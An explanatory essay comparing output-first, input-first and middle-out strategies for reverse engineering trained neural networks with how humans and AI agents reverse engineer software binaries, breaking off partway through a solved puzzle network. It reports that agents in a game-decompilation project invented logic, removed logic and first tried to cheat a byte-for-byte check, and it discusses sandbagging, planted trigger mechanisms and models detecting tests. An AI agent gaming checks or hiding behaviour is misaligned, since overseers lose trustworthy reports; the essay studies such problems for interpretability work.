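# Top-down, bottom-up and middle-out reverse engineering of trained neural networks

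## What it means to reverse engineer a network, and the three places to start

Reverse engineering a neural network means working out, from the finished network, the procedure it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Developers design the training process, but nobody writes this procedure down. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and the procedure exists only as those numbers. The field that tries to recover it is called mechanistic interpretability, and its researchers often compare the work to recovering source code from a compiled program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines success as understanding a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

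An analyst can start from an output and trace back through its causes (output-first tracing), start with the earliest layers and explain later ones in terms of them (input-first building), or pick an internal representation and follow it in both directions (middle-out). In a network of a dozen neurons the choice hardly matters, because the analyst can look at everything. That is impossible in a large language model, so the starting point largely determines what the analyst examines. The choice matters most when the analyst is looking for a mechanism for deceiving users, or for behaving well only under test.

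### Inside a trained network

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations, which are the numbers a layer computes, depend on the input. A neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

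Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. These vectors pass up through the layers, and each layer adds to them. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this to the vectors h:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

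h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running total is called the residual stream. Every component only adds to it, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier components, and an analyst can examine what each one contributed.

Attention heads carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately, using the formula MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the Ws and bs are learned weights and σ is the nonlinear function. The entries of the vector σ(W₁h + b₁) are the MLP neurons.

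At the top, a matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so if the logit for "Paris" is 2 higher than the logit for "Rome", "Paris" is e² (about 7.4) times as probable. Analysts often measure this logit difference to find out how much a component matters to an answer.

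### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

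For example, a layer of two neurons can represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, we multiply the activation by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and add the products. If only the second feature is present, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87) and the three readings are about −0.5, 1 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, leaving only the second feature. The first neuron takes a nonzero value for all three features, so an analyst can learn little from its value alone. But when the first and second features occur together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and their readings are only about 0.5 each. Superposition therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large models, since neurons with several meanings can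 also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to undo the packing. It rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the standard form, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out, it has an encoder and a decoder:

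f = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D f + c

Here f is longer than h and records how strongly each dictionary entry is active, the columns of D are the entries' directions, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction and the second penalizes using many entries, with λ setting the balance. Without the second term, the encoder could just copy h, because f has more entries than h. In the two-neuron layer above, if the rows of E and the columns of D are the three feature directions and b and c are zero, the activation (−0.5, 0.87) gives f = (0, 1, 0) and an almost perfect reconstruction. A person or another language model still has to name the entry, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

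Real dictionaries do much worse than this. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with an SAE's reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. GPT-4's error rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the SAE had failed to capture something GPT-4 used.

### Ablation and activation patching

Analysts may be able to read a concept from a network's activations even if the network never uses it, so they intervene to test what affects the output. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a component by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs or to its value on another input, then measure how the output changes. The choice of replacement can affect the result. For example, if a component's activations always lie on a circle, their average is the circle's centre, a value that the rest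 of the network has never received. Any damage to the output may then be due more to this unusual value than to the loss of the component.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a network with the corresponding activation from another run. The usual example has three runs. The clean run, on "The capital city of France is", yields "Paris". The corrupt run, on the same sentence about Italy, yields "Rome". The patched run repeats the clean run with a single activation taken from the corrupt one. The effect of the patched component is M(clean) − M(patched), where M is a measure such as the logit difference between Paris and Rome. If the effect is large, the component was necessary for the answer. The reverse experiment patches a clean activation into the corrupt run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. Both experiments can find only what differs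 between the two prompts, so they miss components that make the answer a city, which both prompts need.

A null result also doesn't rule out that the ablated part contributes to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies from input to input. The measured effect then combines the head's contribution with the network's response to losing it.

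### When a network counts as reverse engineered

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. If validation fails, the analyst returns to one of the earlier steps. The first step requires a guess, because attention heads, neurons, directions and circuits are all candidate parts. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an analysis built on the wrong parts is bound to fail. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of part as a hypothesis and checking it against the neighbouring levels, for example by removing a selective neuron and testing whether the rest of the population still carries out the computation.

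They also distinguish a component's causal relevance from its role. If ablating a component changes the output, the component is causally relevant, but this doesn't show what operation it performs. To establish its role, an analyst must say what the component computes and derive predictions that differ from those of a rival account, such as which downstream quantities should change and which should stay the same.

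Barez and colleagues turn parts of this into scores. The necessity of a set of components is 1 minus the ratio of performance with the set ablated to normal performance. Its sufficiency is the ratio of performance with everything else ablated to normal performance. Specificity is the set's effect on the target behaviour as a share of its effects on that behaviour and a group of control behaviours. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. They report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

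More than one explanation of a network can score perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) require an explanation to contain a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (its location in the network), and they tested whether either is unique. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every sub-network. They found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and the neurons in each could be read as logic gates in about 536 different ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for where each could be located in the network. They found 159 perfect placements, including at least one for each algorithm.

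The number of explanations depended on both the task and the network's size. XOR on two binary inputs has only four cases, which gives a wrong explanation few chances to fail, and the number of explanations fell when the researchers trained one network on up to four gates at once. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Whether language models show a similar pattern is unknown, since nobody can enumerate their circuits. It is safe to infer that a circuit's ability to reproduce an output is weak evidence for an explanation of that circuit, and that predictions about new inputs and interventions should count for more.

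### Three strategies on one small network

The three strategies differ in their first step, in the unit they work on and in the point at which the analyst may stop.

| Strategy | First step | Unit of work | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-first tracing | Choose an output or behaviour | A component or connection that affects it | The trace reaches the input, or the remaining components have negligible effects |
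| Input-first building | Identify features in the earliest layers | A feature, explained as a combination of earlier features | The explained features account for the output |
| Middle-out | Choose an internal representation | That representation and its links in both directions | The analyst can say what produces it and what it changes |

Take an invented mail filter with three inputs, each 0 or 1: L (the message contains a link), U (the sender is unknown) and C (the message contains a certain code word). It has three neurons in its first layer and one in its second:

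p = ReLU(L + U − 1), q = ReLU(C), r = ReLU(U)

s = ReLU(p − q + 0·r)

y = 4s − 2

The filter blocks a message when y is positive.

| Message | L, U, C | p | q | r | s | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link, unknown sender | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 (block) |
| Link, known sender | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 (pass) |
| Link, unknown sender, code word | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 (pass) |

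An analyst who works output-first asks why the filter blocks the first message, and uses the second for contrast. Ablating s moves y from 2 to −2, and so does patching p from the second run into the first. Patching r doesn't change y because its weight is zero, and patching q doesn't because neither message has the code word. The trace ends at L and U, with the circuit p → s and the explanation "block links from unknown senders". On mail without the code word, this circuit scores 1 for both necessity and sufficiency. It agrees with the full network on seven of the eight possible inputs, all except the one that someone planted.

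Input-first building begins with the weights of the first layer. The neuron p is active only when L and U are both 1, q copies the code word and r copies the unknown sender. The analyst can then read the second layer as "p, unless q", and so finds the exception without having suspected it. The drawback is that the analyst describes every neuron, including r, before discovering that nothing downstream depends on r. Describing one unused neuron takes little work, but describing every entry in a dictionary of 16 million takes far more.

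What an analyst learns by working middle-out depends on where they start. Suppose they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from activations, to detect unknown senders. The probe finds r and scores perfectly. The analyst then traces forward by ablating r and sees no change on any input, so the filter contains this information but does not use it. Suppose instead that something draws their attention to q. They trace it back to the code word, then trace forward by setting q to 1 on the first message, and y falls from 2 to −2. This quickly exposes the exception. The effect of q occurs at s, which leads the analyst to p.

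Since the filter exists to make these differences visible, it says nothing about how often each strategy succeeds on networks that training has produced.

### What "top-down" and "bottom-up" mean, and to whom

Researchers don't agree on what "top-down" and "bottom-up" mean. One influential usage comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which borrows it from neuroscience. On what the paper calls the Sherringtonian view, cognition results from connections between individual neurons; on the Hopfieldian view, it results from patterns of activity across populations of neurons. The paper accordingly calls circuit work bottom-up. It calls its own method, which finds a direction for a concept such as honesty and then monitors or manipulates it, top-down. In this usage, the terms refer to the size of the unit being studied. A programmer, however, may use "top-down"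 to mean starting from a program's purpose and working down to the code responsible, in which case the term refers to the direction of the analysis. Tracing a circuit back from an output is bottom-up in the first sense and top-down in the second.

Later papers use the terms in still more senses. *UniCog* (2026) describes top-down approaches as starting from observable behaviour and counts circuit reconstruction as bottom-up, although circuit work also commonly starts from a behaviour. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the logit lens, which reads intermediate activations through the model's output matrix, as bottom-up. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) distinguish the two by when the hypothesis is formed. Top-down work proposes an algorithm and then tries to align it with the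 network, while bottom-up work isolates a circuit and then interprets it. Méloux and colleagues call these "what-then-where" and "where-then-what", which is clearer. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes using predefined concepts from recovering structure without them. Rai and colleagues, who give their own definitions, concede that the boundary is often blurred in practice.

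"Output-first", "input-first" and "middle-out" refer only to where the work starts. From here on, "top-down" and "bottom-up" appear only where particular authors use them.

Sharkey and colleagues make a more useful division between reverse engineering, in their narrower sense, and concept-based interpretability. Reverse engineering starts with components and tries to work out their roles, while concept-based interpretability starts with a role, such as "represents that the statement is false", and looks for components that fill it. This division doesn't line up with the three strategies. A middle-out analyst who starts from a probe is doing concept-based work, and one who starts from an unlabelled SAE feature is not. Output-first tracing is usually a mixture, because a human has to define the task before there is an output to trace. The division shows how much the analyst must suspect in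 advance, since a probe can find only a concept for which someone has thought to collect examples.

### What makes a strategy reliable

Reliability here has three parts: how often a strategy finds a mechanism known to be present, how often it reports one that is absent, and how much time and prior knowledge it requires. None of these is very informative alone. If analysts find a planted mechanism in seven of ten models, the strategy looks good, but much less so if they also report one in six of ten models that have none. Prior knowledge matters because a hint can make the mechanism much easier to find. For example, telling the analyst of the mail filter to look for a code word would make all three strategies succeed immediately.

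The first two parts require cases with a known answer. Researchers can create them by writing a network's weights by hand, compiling a simple program into weights, or deliberately training a model to have a particular flaw. Safety researchers usually mean this last kind of model when they use the term "model organism". False reports are the harder of the two to count because several incompatible explanations may fit one network. A workable rule is to count a report as false when interventions on the network don't have the effects it predicts, whether or not it matches what the network's makers had in mind.

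Safety-relevant mechanisms are harder to find than ordinary ones, partly because they may be rare. If a code word occurs in one message per million, a random sample of 10,000 messages has about a 1 per cent chance of containing it, and averages computed on that sample will show no problem. Rarity also affects the tools used to find these mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had them.

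A mechanism may also be conditional. In the mail filter, q changes the verdict only when a message combines a link, an unknown sender and a code word, so ablating q on any other message has no effect. A mechanism may also be concealed, as when a model deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities (sandbagging). Training that rewards a model for passing evaluations can favour such concealment. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent, and they list intentions hidden from the outputs among the cases that most need internal inspection. But a model trained on text about deception may well have a feature that is active whenever somebody in the text is lying, and distinguishing that feature from a mechanism that makes the model lie requires interventions on the model's own behaviour.

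## How people reverse engineer software binaries

Programmers write most software in languages such as C, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of instructions for a processor. The binary does what the source code specified, but the compiler drops the comments and much of the structure that made the source readable, and developers often remove the names of functions and variables too. Security analysts study binaries to find flaws in a product or to learn what a piece of malware does. Like someone reverse engineering a trained network, they must choose where to start, and researchers have recorded what analysts choose.

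Research on how people reverse engineer software is limited. *Empirical Studies on Adversarial Reverse Engineering with Students* (Zhang, De Sutter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature and found 31 separate experiments and user studies with human reverse engineers, 15 of them on strategies. Several had fewer than ten participants.

An analyst's main tool is a disassembler, which translates a binary's machine instructions into assembly code. It divides the code into functions, and each function into basic blocks, which are sequences of instructions that the processor executes in order without branching. It also lists cross-references, which show where each function is called. Reading this output is a form of static analysis, which means studying the program without running it. For dynamic analysis, the analyst runs the program in a debugger, which can pause it so that the analyst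 can inspect or change its memory.

### What experts do first

In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) asked 16 experienced reverse engineers to repeat a recent analysis of a program while sharing their screens. Most of the programs were real malware, firmware, system software or applications. The researchers divided the reverse engineers’ work into three phases: overview, sub-component scanning and focused experimentation.

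In the overview, the analyst finds out roughly what the program does and which parts deserve attention. Fifteen of the 16 analysts began by listing the program's strings (text stored in the file, such as error messages) and API calls (requests to the operating system or a library, for example to open a file). Seven also ran the program to see how it behaved. One of them saw a pop-up saying that the free version had limited features. There was nowhere to enter an access code, so he inferred that the program checked his licence over the web. He then searched the disassembled code for the pop-up's text, expecting to find the check nearby.

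Next, the analyst skims the parts identified in the overview. One malware analyst saw the names of several well-known websites in a function, followed by calls that tried to connect to each. He concluded, without working through every instruction, that the malware was testing for an internet connection.

By the third phase, the analyst has a specific hypothesis to test. Thirteen of the 16 analysts tested theirs by running the code under chosen conditions, 12 of them in a debugger. Five altered the binary. One was studying malware that checked for a debugger, so he changed the check to always report that there was none. Another analyst thought a piece of malware was using Blowfish, a published encryption method. He downloaded an open-source version, compared its structure with the malware's function, and ran both on a file of zeros to check whether the malware's author had modified the method.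 Analysts mostly read code line by line only as a last resort, and the researchers saw nobody read more than 50 lines this way. After each experiment, the analyst returned to scanning with new questions raised by the results.

Searching for the pop-up's text is output-first tracing, because it starts from something the program displays and looks for the code behind it. Five of the analysts sometimes skipped the overview and started at `main`, the function where a C program begins, which is closer to input-first building. Analysts work middle-out when they pick a suspicious API call from a list, find what calls it and then follow what the program does with the result. Nearly all the experts began with such a list, so middle-out comes closest to describing their habit.

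Votipka and colleagues did not measure how often the habit succeeds, and they say that a study of this kind cannot show how effective a process is. The participants also chose their own examples and already knew how each analysis had ended.

In one of the examples, an analyst showed that a program could not read a variable before anything had been written to it by checking every path through the relevant function, which is difficult to do with a network. The function had only four paths. He scanned each one from the end upwards and dropped it as soon as he found a write, which eliminated two. The other two always returned −1, which made the program exit before it read the variable.

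### Beacons and older theories of program comprehension

While scanning, analysts look for beacons, which are patterns that let them guess what a piece of code does without reading it line by line. One participant noticed that a short function in a card game counted from 0 to 51, recognised a deck of cards, and stopped reading. Seven participants searched the web for unusual constants, because some algorithms contain numbers that identify them. MD5, which turns any input into a short fingerprint, is one such algorithm, and one of the puzzle networks discussed later computes it.

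Analysts also use rules of thumb when they don't recognise anything. One analyst starts with the largest functions, and another ignores any function with a hundred cross-references, assuming it is probably an error check added by the compiler.

The term "beacon" comes from older research on how programmers understand source code. In 1983 Ruven Brooks proposed that programmers start with a hypothesis about the whole program, break it into narrower hypotheses and look for beacons that confirm them. Nancy Pennington's experiments, published in 1987, suggested that the programmers she studied instead began by working out the order in which the code's steps ran, and only later worked out what those steps achieved in the world outside the program. In the 1990s Anneliese von Mayrhauser and Marie Vans combined the two accounts in a model in which programmers switch between these processes.

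*A Task Analysis of Static Binary Reverse Engineering for Security* (Nyre-Yu, Butler and Bolstad) describes such hybrid models as the usual explanation of how people understand source code. In its summary, "top-down" means using knowledge of the programming domain to guide the analysis, and "bottom-up" means reading lines and grouping them into larger units. An analyst who starts at the output and reads every line on the way back would be working bottom-up by this definition. The hybrid models therefore support combining prior knowledge with close reading, but they don't specify which end of the program to start from.

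Votipka and colleagues found two main differences between the reverse engineers they studied and ordinary programmers. First, programmers fixing a bug usually know which area of the code to look at, so they don't need an overview as reverse engineers do. Second, reverse engineers use a wider range of beacons, including traces left by the compiler, because the names that programmers rely on are often missing.

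### Forward, backward or in sequence

In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the starting point matters. They recruited students from three universities and players from leading capture-the-flag teams, which compete to solve security puzzles. Seventy-two people completed the experiment, which recorded 272 hours of work. AI safety researchers later modelled auditing games for language models on capture-the-flag contests.

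Each participant analysed two stripped binaries and had to describe an input that would make each print "Success!!". Test 1 was a small server that printed the message once three clients had connected. Test 2 managed lists of numbers and printed the message if the user chose a certain option and supplied a sorted list of at least four numbers. Both contained functions unrelated to the solution. Participants worked on a website that looked like a disassembler but blurred every basic block except the one under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could log what each person read and for how long.

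They classified each person's route by its starting point and by how the person handled calls. A forward route started at `main` and followed the program's calls, a backward route involved finding the code that printed the success message and tracing its callers, and a sequential route went through the functions regardless of their role. Depth-first readers followed one chain of calls to the bottom, while breadth-first readers looked at all the functions called from one place before going deeper. People without a clear preference counted as hybrid.

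| Group | Forward | Backward | Sequential | Depth-first | Breadth-first | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, Test 1 | 33 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 28 |
| Novices, Test 2 | 26 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 22 |
| Experts, Test 1 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 23 |
| Experts, Test 2 | 25 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 15 |

The participants were 39 novices and 33 experts, and in each test every person counts once under the first three strategies and once under the last three. Most people in both groups worked forward. Experts worked backward somewhat more often than novices, but only eight people did so in the first test and 13 in the second. Middle-out was not a category, so someone who began at an interesting function in the middle would have been counted under one of the other strategies.

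The researchers then tested whether solution times differed between strategies by more than chance would explain. The p-values for forward, backward and sequential work were 0.17 in Test 1 and 0.19 in Test 2, so if strategy made no difference, gaps at least as large as these would still appear in nearly a fifth of such experiments. The p-values for depth-first, breadth-first and hybrid work were 0.14 and 0.2. Mantovani and colleagues conclude that a person can be very efficient with almost any strategy.

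This is weak evidence that the strategies are equally good. The backward groups were small, and total times ranged from 24 to 941 minutes, so a moderate advantage could easily have gone unnoticed. Participants also chose their own strategies, so differences in skill may have hidden differences between the strategies or been mistaken for them. Only 72 of the 95 people who responded to the invitation completed both tests, so if a strategy led people to give up, the solution times would not reflect it.

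Sequential reading looks worse than the overall result suggests. Only novices used it, and every novice took at least 178 minutes over the two tests.

### What the faster analysts left out

The groups differed more clearly in how much code they read. The two programs had 155 basic blocks between them, of which 94 were on the path to the solution. The median expert never opened 24 blocks, while the median novice skipped six. Experts also dismissed about 22 per cent of blocks after a single look of less than two seconds, compared with 7 per cent for novices. Experts often read the first few blocks of a function, saw that it only handled errors, and moved on.

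This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used speed to define expertise. They counted everyone who finished in less than 172 minutes as an expert, because that was the slowest time among people who said they reverse engineered binaries often or usually. But the pattern also appears within the expert group. In Test 2 the five fastest experts visited between 60 and 80 per cent of the blocks, and the five slowest between 80 and 100 per cent.

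Skipping useless code was only part of the experts' advantage, because they were also faster at the relevant code. In Test 2, both groups spent a little over 8 per cent of their time on useless functions, but the novices took nearly four times as long overall.

The fastest people also didn't start by surveying the whole program. In studies of source code, programmers often look at 70 per cent of the code in the first 30 per cent of their time. Only 36 per cent of the experts did this, compared with 69 per cent of the novices, and none of the five fastest experts in Test 2 did. This is consistent with the overview phase that Votipka and colleagues described, because listing strings and API calls lets people avoid reading most of the code.

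It is unclear how far these results apply to larger programs, because the tests had only 146 and 207 lines of source code. Mantovani and colleagues expect strategy to matter more in larger programs, where a preliminary survey may also be more useful. The blurred display slowed participants down and discouraged quick glances at neighbouring blocks. Participants also couldn't run the code, although most of the analysts in the interview study tested their hypotheses that way. Finally, participants knew which output they were trying to produce, so they could always work backward from it, whereas an analyst looking for an unknown flaw has no such output to start from.

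Nyre-Yu and colleagues studied a task closer to that situation. They gave 12 analysts up to two hours with a small program that was supposed to unlock a device only if the user's password allowed full privileges or the last password check was recent enough. The analysts, who again could not run the code, had to determine whether someone could bypass these checks. The program actually unlocked the device for anyone who started it with more than five arguments (the words typed after a program's name).

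Four of the 12 analysts found the flaw. All 12 had at least two years' experience, and the four with more than ten years all missed it. The sample is too small to suggest that experience is a drawback, but it shows that skilled people can miss a planted flaw in a small program even when they know what kind of flaw to look for. The instructions mentioned passwords and timestamps, but the flaw depended on neither. Eleven of the 12 said they would have liked to run the program.

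The study also raises doubts about how distinct the three phases are. The analysts moved constantly between forming hypotheses, gathering information and testing, in no standard order. Nyre-Yu and colleagues point out that people who reconstruct an old analysis tend to forget steps that led nowhere, so their accounts may be tidier than the original work.

### AI agents and the exact check

Human analysts skip most of a program because reading is slow, but reading time limits AI agents much less. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports results on SRE-Bench, a test of software reverse engineering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 per cent of the binary challenges in one attempt and 99.2 per cent within four, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 and 68.7 per cent respectively.

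The largest change has been in reconstructing video games. Hobbyists had long practised matching decompilation, in which they write source code that compiles into the same bytes as the original game. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that this suits AI agents because a program can compare the two binaries and return a pass or a fail, so an agent can keep trying for hours without a person checking its work.

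The method needs no theory about which functions matter. Lewis's *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* describes a script for the game *Snowboard Kids 2* that repeatedly scores the remaining functions by difficulty and gives the easiest one to Anthropic's model Claude. The share of matching code had risen from 20 to 25 per cent between early September and mid-November 2025. After Claude began working this way, the share reached 45 per cent by 2 December, according to a chart that Willison described.

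By October 2026 agents had become so effective that decomp.dev, a website where volunteers coordinated projects to reverse engineer video games, announced that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the site's administrator told users that a moderately sized game had once taken several contributors years. TechSpot notes that many of the agents' recent successes built on five or six years of volunteers' work.

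A project to rebuild the 2009 shooter *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* shows how much automated decompilation depends on the way its output is checked. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, began with three agents writing code and a fourth reviewing it. Within a month they had decompiled about 80 per cent of the game, which started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but the agents had invented some logic, removed other logic that they considered unnecessary, and got the types of many values wrong. The reviewer missed these errors because nobody had defined what counted as correct, and it often accepted the justifications in the other agents' comments instead of comparing the code with the original.

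Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic test of whether each function matched, so he added a byte-for-byte check. The agents first tried to cheat it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*. But by October, the rebuilt game contained 99 per cent of the original functions, and 83 per cent matched exactly. The project took three months and, by Heumann's estimate, used 600 to 700 billion tokens.

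Working through every part of a program is therefore practical when each part has its own exact check. The starting point then matters little, because the agents will eventually get to everything. But an exact match shows only that the new source code produces the original instructions. It doesn't show what a function is for, and a faithful reconstruction of the program that Nyre-Yu and colleagues used would contain that program's flaw, which someone would still have to notice.

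Neural networks have no equivalent check. An analyst who has a network's weights can already copy them perfectly, so reproducing them achieves nothing. Analysts need a shorter description that a person can understand, but no compiler turns a description such as "block links from unknown senders" back into the same weights. They have to measure how closely the description predicts what the network does instead. Several incompatible explanations can all score perfectly on such a test, as Méloux and colleagues found with their tiny XOR networks. Without a clear standard of correctness, a team of agents that explains a network's features could well repeat the first month of Heumann's project and produce descriptions that are easy to read but wrong.

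### Olah's parallel between binaries and networks

Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, did much to develop the comparison between reverse engineering software binaries and reverse engineering neural networks. His *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) matches the two item by item.

| Software | Neural network |
|---|---|
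| Binary | Parameters |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state or memory | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

A network's parameters are fixed weights that, like a binary's instructions, determine what happens to any input. The architecture determines how the network applies those weights. The same weights would mean something else in another architecture, just as the same bytes would do something different on another processor. Activations change with every input, as a program's memory does while it runs. Programmers think of that memory in terms of variables, such as a counter or a password, and the corresponding units in a network are neurons or directions in activation space.

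Olah uses the parallel to explain why anyone should look inside a network. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can understand a large network by checking what it does with each one. The list program in Test 2 also accepts an enormous number of lists, but an analyst can understand it from 207 lines of code, because the code describes its behaviour far more compactly than a table of inputs and outputs would. A network's parameters are also a finite description, though a much longer one.

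To read that description, the analyst needs to know what the variables are. The statement `y = x + 5` means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. A weight is just as unclear on its own, since it describes only how strongly one activation affects another. Reverse engineers of software usually have to work out what each variable means, and sometimes also where in memory one variable ends and the next begins. Olah considers dividing activations into parts that can be understood separately to be arguably the central task of mechanistic interpretability, and more important than finding modules. A program written as one giant function would be difficult to understand, but he finds the prospect of a program whose memory has no coherent variables "terrifying".

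### Where the parallel breaks down

Superposition makes that prospect fairly realistic. Processors work on bytes, which encourages programmers and compilers to give each value its own place in memory. In Test 1, one counter holds the number of clients, and the program compares it with three. Olah notes that nonlinear functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately and so encourage a similar separation, but that many neurons still respond to several unrelated things. If the server were a network with superposition, the count might be spread over hundreds of neurons that also carried other information. Before tracing the count either way, the analyst would have to find the direction in activation space that represents it. A sparse autoencoder can suggest candidates, but its dictionary is an approximation.

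Networks also lack the landmarks that 15 of the 16 experts started from. Even a stripped binary usually contains readable text and the names of library functions, but a language model's weights contain neither. The only labelled places are at the two ends, where each token in the vocabulary has its own input vector and output score. This makes output-first and input-first work easier to begin than middle-out work, whereas in software middle-out work is easier to begin. To start in the middle of a network, analysts first have to create landmarks, for example by training a probe or collecting the inputs that most strongly activate a feature.

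It is also harder to know which parts of a neural network to skip. A program's calls and branches are explicit, so an expert can often see that a block only handles errors and skip it. In a standard transformer, nearly every weight takes part in processing every token, and each layer can use the output of every earlier layer. A component with no effect on the tested inputs may still matter on others, as the mail filter's code-word neuron did. The analyst could rule out the undefined variable because he had four paths to check, but a language model has no comparably short list of paths.

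Networks, however, are much easier to experiment on. Anyone with a network's weights and enough computing power can run it, record every activation and replace any of them. A debugger can similarly read and change a program's memory, but some programs are difficult to run. One participant in the interview study resorted to reading a cheap camera's code because emulating its hardware would have taken too long. The analyst who disabled the malware's debugger check made one change by hand, whereas interpretability researchers can automate thousands. They can also change a value slightly instead of switching it on or off, and use calculus to estimate the effect of small changes to all the activations at once. Most programs don't allow this because they contain too many abrupt yes-or-no decisions.

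Malware may behave differently when it detects a debugger. Recording a neural network's activations doesn't change its computation, so the network can't detect the recording the way malware detects a debugger. However, the analyst's prompt can still reveal that the model is being tested.

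## Two puzzle networks with known answers

Analysts who explain a network usually have no known answer to check their explanation against. Puzzle makers can provide one by deciding in advance what the network should compute. Two such puzzles have detailed published solutions. A person set every weight in the first network by hand, while the second network learned its weights through training.

### The MD5 network

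In February 2025 Jane Street, a trading firm, published a neural network with all its weights and asked readers to work out what it did. The firm gave one example, the input "vegetable dog" with the output 0, and suggested starting with the last two layers. The network outputs 0 for almost every input, and its designers made sure that the usual method of nudging an input towards a higher output would not find an exception.

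The firm's account of the solution, published in early 2026, follows a university student called Alex. He followed the hint and started from the output. The weights were all whole numbers, which ordinary training doesn't produce, so he saw immediately that someone had designed the network.

The second-to-last layer has 48 neurons in three groups of 16. Each group receives the same 16 values, and only the biases differ, by 1 from each group to the next. For a value v and a target x, the last layer combines the three copies with weights of 1, −2 and 1:

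ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a later solution, lists the 16 targets. The first is 199, which gives these results:

| v | ReLU(v − 200) | ReLU(v − 199) | ReLU(v − 198) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 198 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 199 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 |
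| 255 | 55 | 56 | 57 | 55 − 112 + 57 = 0 |

All three neurons are zero below the target, and their contributions cancel above it. The total is therefore 1 when v equals x and 0 for every other whole number. The last layer adds the 16 totals and a bias of −15, so 16 matches give 1, 15 matches give 0, and fewer give a negative number, which becomes 0 in the output. The network thus outputs 1 only if the earlier layers produce 16 particular bytes (numbers from 0 to 255).

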